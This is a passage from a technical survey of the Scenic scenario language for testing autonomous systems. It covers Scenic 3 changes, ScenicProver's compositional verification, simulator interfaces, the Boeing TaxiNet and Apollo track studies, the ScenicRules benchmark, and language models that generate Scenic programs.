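- A program must create objects with the keyword `new`, so `ego = Car` becomes `ego = new Car`.
- A monitor needs parentheses after its name, and it has no effect until the program activates it with `require monitor`.
- A program can no longer set `heading` directly, because Scenic computes it from the 3D orientation. It has to use `facing` instead.

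Other changes are easier to overlook because they cause no error message. Scenic no longer requires every object to be visible from the ego car, so an old program for training images may now produce scenes in which the car of interest is out of view. Programmers can restore the old rule by setting an object's `requireVisible` property to true. Scenic also includes tools for porting 2D programs.

The 2023 paper promised 3D versions of Scenic's pruning methods, which rule out positions that cannot meet a scenario's requirements before sampling. These have been only partly implemented, if at all. In May 2024, Scenic's documentation listed two methods: pruning by containment, which applies to regions in general, and pruning by relative heading, which still works only on flat, polygonal regions. It omitted pruning by size, the 2019 method that uses the width of a group of cars. Scenic's notes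 for version 3.1.0 mention no change to pruning.

### Verifying a system part by part

An engineer who tests a whole car in simulation has to run all the tests again after any change to the car. In *ScenicProver* (November 2025), Vin, Miller and colleagues, including Fremont and Seshia, presented a tool that analyzes the parts of a system separately and combines the results.

The engineer describes each component and gives it a contract, which consists of an assumption A and a guarantee G, both temporal formulas that can contain Scenic expressions. A run satisfies the contract if G holds whenever A does. The evidence for a contract can be a set of simulations, a proof in the proof assistant Lean 4, or something the engineer assumes, such as a sensor manufacturer's specification.

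Each piece of evidence gives a lower bound p on the probability that the contract holds, with a confidence c. If two components have bounds p₁ and p₂, the probability that both contracts hold is at least

p₁ + p₂ − 1

with confidence c₁ × c₂. The first formula holds even if the components tend to fail together. The second assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent, but this matters little at high confidence. Two bounds with 99.9% confidence each give 99.8% with the assumption, and practically the same without it.

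The main test case is an automatic emergency braking system that must keep a car more than 5 m behind the car in front. A radar, a laser and a camera each estimate the distance, and the system uses the median. The authors assume that the radar is accurate to within 0.1 m if the car in front is at least 1.8 m wide, and that the laser is equally accurate in clear weather. When both conditions hold, two of the three estimates are within 0.1 m of the truth, so the median is too, whatever the camera's estimate is. The authors proved this step in Lean. They also proved that the controller brakes fully whenever the estimated distance is too small, and they assumed that braking works as expected at least 99% of the time.

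Wide cars in clear weather make up 35% of the scenario, so ScenicProver can run all its simulations on the remaining 65%. After eight hours, its lower bound for the perception system was 95.59%. Combined with the 99% for the brakes, this gives 94.59% for the whole car, with 99.8% confidence. Eight hours without the sensor guarantees gave 91.55%, which ScenicProver passed within 15 minutes when it used them.

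The result applies only to the simulated system, and the gap between simulation and reality is left to future work. It also depends on the assumed sensor guarantees, which were not tested. The contract covers speeds up to 5.4 m/s (about 19 km/h), and a run with faster cars satisfies it automatically. The tool is meant for systems that contain neural networks, but this one has none. Its "camera" takes the true distance from the simulator and adds a little random noise.

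A later version of the paper adds a drone that flies along a wall in wind and must stay at least 1 m away from the wall and the ground. After eight hours, the bound was 99.81% with the sensor and flight guarantees and 99.61% without them, both with 99.9% confidence. No simulated flight failed in either analysis. If all n runs succeed, the lower bound is

p = (1 − c)^(1/n)

which gives 99.61% for the 1,752 flights simulated without the guarantees. With them, the authors simulated 1,738 flights but could count 3,718, because 53% of the scenes lay within the guaranteed conditions and needed no simulation. The improvement therefore comes entirely from the larger count.

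Scenarios, like systems, can be split into parts. In *Scenario-Based Compositional Statistical Model Checking for Safety Specifications*, Pomalapally, Raeesi and colleagues (2026) simulated a driving agent separately on a straight road, a curve, an intersection and a roundabout. From these runs they estimated how often it would obey a rule on longer routes made of the same pieces. The method gives more weight to runs whose starting state resembles the state in which the car would leave the previous piece. It assumes that the agent's actions depend only on the current state.

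For a rule against driving slowly for more than three steps in a row, the estimates of how often the agent met the rule came within 5.4 percentage points of those from simulating the full routes. The worst estimate, for a different rule, was 11.6 points too high because the starting states for some pieces did not match the states in which the car arrived.

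## Simulator connections and use in industry and research

Connecting Scenic to a simulator takes two pieces of code, a world model and a simulator interface.

### The world model and the interface

A Scenic program imports a library called the world model, which describes what the simulator contains. According to Scenic's *Interfacing to New Simulators*, the world model can include classes for types of objects, regions for places such as individual roads, and a workspace that marks where objects may be placed.

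Scenic connects to a simulator through Python code that sends it scenes and actions and reads back its state. Developers write this code by extending two classes. According to Scenic's reference manual, `Simulator` represents a connection that can serve many runs, and `Simulation` handles a single run. Some actions use features specific to one simulator. In CARLA, for example, a behavior can turn on the simulator's own autopilot for a car and set the percentage of traffic lights the car ignores.

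An interface for still scenes can be simpler. The one for the flight simulator X-Plane uses a plugin that gives access to named values such as an aircraft's position or the cloud type. A Scenic program can put a probability distribution on any of these values. The interface sets them at the start of a test, and X-Plane then runs the simulation.

Since version 3.0, users can also save a simulation and replay it. Replay works only if the simulator behaves the same way each time, and Scenic reports an error if the replay diverges from the original.

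### One program in several driving simulators

Every driving simulator has cars, lanes and intersections, so Scenic 2 added a shared driving library that defines them independently of any simulator. The library reads road maps in OpenDRIVE, a standard format, and lets a program refer to their lanes and intersections. Each simulator's own world model adds the details specific to that simulator. Scenic's documentation gives an example scenario that runs in both CARLA and LGSVL, a driving simulator from LG Electronics.

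If the program for the badly parked car uses only cars, lanes and behaviors from the driving library, it can run in either CARLA or LGSVL without changes. The user selects CARLA with the command-line option `--model scenic.simulators.carla.model`, or LGSVL by replacing `carla` with `lgsvl` in that option. A program that specifies a Toyota Prius by its name in CARLA's catalog is not portable in this way.

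LGSVL is no longer a practical choice. LG suspended development on January 1, 2022. The source code is still public, but the last release needs an LG cloud service to create and start simulations, and LG promised to run that service only until the end of June 2022. Volunteers have started a local replacement called SORA SVL.

The table combines the list in Scenic's *Supported Simulators* with the project's release notes.

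| Simulator | Domain | Scenes | Maintained? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA | Driving | Moving | Yes, tested up to CARLA 0.9.16 |
| MetaDrive | Driving | Moving | Yes, added in Scenic 3.1.0 |
| Newtonian (built in) | Driving, for debugging | Moving | Yes, improved in Scenic 3.1.0 |
| Webots | Robotics | Moving | Main interface available, but two older world models need a 2018 version of Webots |
| X-Plane | Taxiing aircraft | Still starting scene | Unclear; the interface is part of VerifAI |
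| Grand Theft Auto V | Images of cars | Still | Unclear; no changes in the notes for 3.0 and 3.1 |
| LGSVL | Driving | Moving | No, LG stopped development in 2022 |

Version 3.1.0 also added an experimental way to read simulated sensors in CARLA and MetaDrive, and Scenic can now save measurements over time directly to files. The newest version of Scenic on PyPI, the public index of Python packages, was 3.1.1 in early December 2026. PyPI also lists May 2026 releases of both Scenic and VerifAI.

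### Boeing's taxiing aircraft

TaxiNet is an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along a runway. A neural network uses images from a camera on the right wing to estimate how far the aircraft is from the centerline and at what angle. A hand-written controller then steers. Boeing required the aircraft to stay within 1.5 m of the centerline.

*Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (Fremont, Chiu and colleagues, 2020) tested TaxiNet in X-Plane. Boeing did not at first tell the Berkeley team which images it had used to train the network, so the team could not aim its tests at known gaps. The team learned the training details after drawing its first conclusions, then trained its own copy of the network and repeated the experiments. The published numbers come from this second round.

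The Scenic program varied the aircraft's position and angle, the time of day, the clouds and the rain. Two thirds of the runs had no rain, and the others used only cloud types that can produce rain. The aircraft started up to 8 m from the centerline and up to 30 degrees off course, so the team relaxed Boeing's rule to require that the aircraft come within 1.5 m of the centerline in the first 10 seconds and stay there until the end of the 30-second run.

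TaxiNet met this rule in only 55.2% of more than 4,000 random runs. In 9.1%, the aircraft left the runway entirely.

To find out why, the team plotted each run's robustness value against the conditions. TaxiNet did badly in the early morning, when the light was dim. It also veered off the runway in runs that started about 1,350 to 1,500 m along, where a second runway crosses and interrupts the painted markings.

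A third weakness was harder to explain. In clear weather, TaxiNet did well at noon but badly between 2 and 3 p.m., even though the runway was still bright. The team noticed that the aircraft's shadow entered the picture shortly after noon and moved across it during the afternoon. They wrote a Scenic program with clear skies that varied only the time of day, and ran it in X-Plane with and without shadows. The afternoon fluctuations disappeared when shadows were turned off.

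The team also reran the failures with the true position and angle in place of the network's estimates. Every run then met the rule, so the failures came from the network and not the controller.

For retraining, the team generated new images with Scenic but kept the training set the same size. They tried the original test program with random sampling and with a sampler that spreads its values more evenly. They then changed the program to produce more images from the start of the runway and from the area around the intersection, whose share rose from 20% to 50%.

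| Training images | Runs that met the rule | Runs that left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original set | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| General program, random samples | 82% | 3.9% |
| General program, evenly spread samples | 83% | 0.6% |
| More images of the intersection and runway start | 86% | 0.5% |

Retraining removed the dependence on time of day and clouds. At the intersection, the aircraft now rarely left the runway but still typically strayed several meters from the centerline. The last network also performed worse than the other two retrained networks on the rest of the runway.

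Part of the improvement is unsurprising, because the new training images came from the same kind of Scenic program as the test runs. The study also found that training on failures can lower performance. When the team trained the first retrained network further with 20% more images, general images raised its success rate from 82% to 85%, but images of the intersection lowered it to 73%. In the Grand Theft Auto V experiments, adding images of a difficult case had not caused such a loss.

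Fremont and colleagues write that a 14% failure rate is clearly too high for a safety-critical system, although TaxiNet was a prototype that Boeing did not intend to deploy. All the tests took place in simulation.

### From simulation to the test track

A failure in a simulator may be due to the simulator and not the vehicle. Fremont, Kim and colleagues examined this problem by repeating simulated tests with a real car (*Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, 2020). They worked with LG and the Northern California branch of the motoring association AAA. They tested a Lincoln MKZ running Apollo 3.5, Baidu's open-source driving software, at the GoMentum Station track in Concord, California. For the simulations, they built a detailed copy of part of the track in the LGSVL simulator from laser scans and photographs.

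In the scenario, the car turns right at an intersection while a pedestrian crosses, hesitates in the road and walks on. Three things varied:

- the delay before the pedestrian started walking, from 7 to 15 seconds
- the distance walked before hesitating, from 4 to 7 m
- the length of the hesitation, from 1 to 3 seconds

A run counted as unsafe if the car's center came within 2.5 m of the pedestrian's center. The front bumper is 2.1 m from the car's center, so an unsafe run could be a collision or a near miss.

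VerifAI ran 1,294 simulations, of which 2% were unsafe. The team picked seven of them to test on the track: two that had failed (F), three that had passed but had settings close to those of failures (M), and two that were safe and had safe neighbors (S). The track tests used a pedestrian dummy on a motorized platform. Eight people needed half a day to set up the equipment and another half day for about 25 runs, so the choice of tests matters.

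| Test | Smallest distance in simulation | Smallest distance in each track run |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | 2.23 m | 2.06, 2.24, 4.02, 6.19 m |
| F2 | 1.91 m | 2.44, 3.24, 1.58, 2.24 m |
| M1 | 4.05 m | 7.20, 7.89 m |
| M2 | 4.78 m | 3.40, 8.01, 14.38, 8.05, 8.48 m |
| M3 | 5.85 m | 1.94, 6.36, 5.73 m |
| S1 | 5.45 m | 2.79, 8.50, 7.85 m |
| S2 | 5.95 m | 6.36, 9.00 m |

Five of the eight track runs of F1 and F2 were unsafe (62.5%), compared with one of the 15 runs of the other tests (6.7%). In one of the five, the car hit the dummy. If the simulated results had no bearing on the real ones, the chance that at least five of the six unsafe runs would be among those eight is about 1%, assuming that the runs are independent.

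Simulation was useful for choosing track tests but much less accurate at predicting what would happen in a particular run. In M3, the car stayed 5.85 m away in simulation but came within 1.94 m of the dummy on the track. Some of the difference came from the equipment, since the platform could not start automatically, so a person had to trigger the dummy when a timer ran out.

The team therefore simulated each of four track runs five more times, using the actual timings from the track. They compared the car's paths with the Skorokhod metric, which measures the worst mismatch in space or time. A path that is 1 m off at one point, or one second late throughout, has a distance of 1. The distances between real and simulated paths ranged from about 5 to 11. The simulated car turned more sharply than the real one, perhaps because the simulator did not model a slight uphill slope correctly.

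Even the five repeated simulations differed from one another, by average distances of 1.1 to 3.7. LGSVL itself is deterministic, so the variation must have come from Apollo or its connection to the simulator. Fremont and colleagues conclude that the simulation was not accurate enough to give guarantees about the real car.

They also replayed the track data to find likely causes. Before the collision, Apollo failed to detect the pedestrian for at least a second. In another unsafe run, it wrongly predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car, and in the remaining four, it switched between yielding and passing. They did not diagnose the simulated failures in the same way, so a test may have failed for different reasons in simulation and on the track.

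The trial is good evidence that some failures found with Scenic are real, but it covers one maneuver and only two failing tests. The team also left out a second group of simulated failures, those with long start delays, because the track equipment could not easily reproduce them.

### A benchmark with conflicting rules

More recent work at Berkeley uses Scenic to compare driving agents. Chang, Beyazit and colleagues (2026), in *ScenicRules*, address situations in which a car cannot obey every rule, for example when it has to leave its lane to avoid a fallen scooter rider. They formalized 19 objectives, from avoiding collisions to passenger comfort, and arranged them by priority. A broken rule adds

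2^m

to a run's error value, where m is the number of rules with lower priority. In the paper's small example, four rules have weights of 8, 4, 1 and 1. A run with a collision (8) and too little space on the right (1) gets an error value of 9 out of 14.

The benchmark contains 200 common scenarios and 27 near-accidents. To choose the common scenarios, the team encoded each possible combination of maneuvers and positions as a short list and repeatedly picked the combination least like those already chosen. The near-accidents come from collision reports that companies filed with California's Department of Motor Vehicles. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash turned summaries of the reports into Scenic programs in about 30 seconds each, and most needed only minor manual corrections.

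Chang and colleagues checked their rule priorities against a data set in which people had chosen the better of two driving paths. The rules matched the majority's choice in 80.9% of cases, close to the 84% rate for a typical annotator.

They then tested a simple rule-based planner and an agent trained by reinforcement learning. The agents broke at least one rule in 76.6% to 99.3% of runs, depending on the agent and the group of scenarios. Driving too close to another car also counts as a violation, so these figures are not crash rates. The error value, which is more informative, averaged 0.47 on a scale from 0 to 1 for the rule-based planner in near-accidents without pedestrians or cyclists, and 0.13 in the corresponding common scenarios.

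### Language models that write Scenic

Language models could let people use Scenic without knowing the language. *David vs. Goliath* (Bauerfeind, Salarpour and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 models of different sizes on writing Scenic programs for CARLA from English descriptions alone. The researchers collected 146 programs with descriptions and set aside 30 for testing.

The researchers measured how many programs compiled and how many produced a valid simulation. They also asked 11 experts to rate the output of five of the models, with these results:

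| Model | Compiled | Produced a simulation | Expert score (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87% | 70% | 52.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 14 billion parameters | 83% | 77% | about 46 |
| Human-written reference | – | – | 93.8 |

The Qwen model is small enough to run on a local computer. An even smaller version with 1.5 billion parameters had the best technical scores of all 13 models, with 90% of its programs compiling and 83% producing a simulation. But its simulations often left out important elements or added things that the description did not mention, so the fact that a program runs is weak evidence that it matches the description.

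With only the description, GPT-4o wrote no programs that compiled. When the prompt included three similar programs, 67% compiled, and adding instructions about Scenic and CARLA raised this to 87%. The five models together earned 337 of 500 points on easy scenarios and 120 on hard ones. All of the models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do considerably better.

In *An LLM-driven Scenario Generation Pipeline Using an Extended Scenic DSL*, Safa, Jiang and Zheng (2026) use GPT-4o mini to read a crash report and its sketch and fill in a structured form with the weather, road type, vehicles and traffic rules. A fixed template, rather than the model, then turns the form into a Scenic program, so the model cannot introduce syntax errors.

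In 50 cases, the forms matched hand-written ones with 99% accuracy overall. Weather and road type were always right, while the vehicles' behavior and positions were right 97% of the time. Two people compared a sample of 20 simulated scenes with the original reports. For two of the six scenarios, more than 80% of their ratings were a full match.

These figures are not comparable with the expert scores for GPT-4o, because choosing "cloudy" or "intersection" from a list is much easier than writing a program. The template also fills gaps in the reports with assumptions. If a report gives no speed, the template uses 10 m/s as a base, and if it gives no direction, the other vehicle comes from the opposite direction. A scene can therefore match its report but differ from the actual crash in details the report left out.

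### Limits and alternatives

Outside researchers have met practical obstacles in using Scenic. Bauerfeind and colleagues found few public Scenic programs, many of which used outdated syntax. They had to update 40 programs written for Scenic 2 and substantially rewrite 33 Grand Theft Auto V examples for CARLA. Results can also change with the map and the simulator version.

Safa and colleagues tested Autoware, a widely used open-source driving system, by running it through CARLA with two separate software bridges. They did this because Scenic does not list a direct connection to Autoware or to AWSIM, the simulator made for it. They note that writing Scenic programs takes expertise, especially for behaviors.

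Scenic is one of several languages for driving scenarios. The original OpenSCENARIO is an XML file format, and GeoScenario uses a similar syntax at a somewhat higher level. M-SDL, from the company Foretellix, is closer to Scenic. In their 2020 track study, Fremont and colleagues judged that M-SDL was more specialized for testing autonomous vehicles but had weaker support for probability and geometry, and no open-source tools for verification. That assessment is six years old and comes from Scenic's own developers. Safa and his coauthors, who had no part in developing Scenic, also chose Scenic for its handling of probability. The earlier system they built on, TARGET, uses fixed coordinates and mostly reproduces a single version of each scenario.

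### Who uses Scenic

Much of the published evidence comes from Scenic's developers and their partners. Fremont and Seshia coauthored all three industrial case studies in Scenic's list of publications: the Boeing and Apollo trials and an entry in the IEEE AV Test Challenge. ScenicRules comes from Iowa State University and Seshia's group at Berkeley, and Nissan provided some of its funding.

Independent research use of Scenic is also well documented. Bauerfeind's team works mainly at Clemson University and Safa's at Macquarie University in Sydney. The CARLA project is only partly independent, since its team contributed a much improved Scenic interface. CARLA's *3rd Party Integrations* includes Scenic alongside established traffic simulators such as SUMO.

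There is much less evidence of Scenic's use inside companies. Boeing and LG employees coauthored the studies of the two trials, and LG helped develop the LGSVL interface. Neither study reports that the companies went on to use Scenic in regular development.
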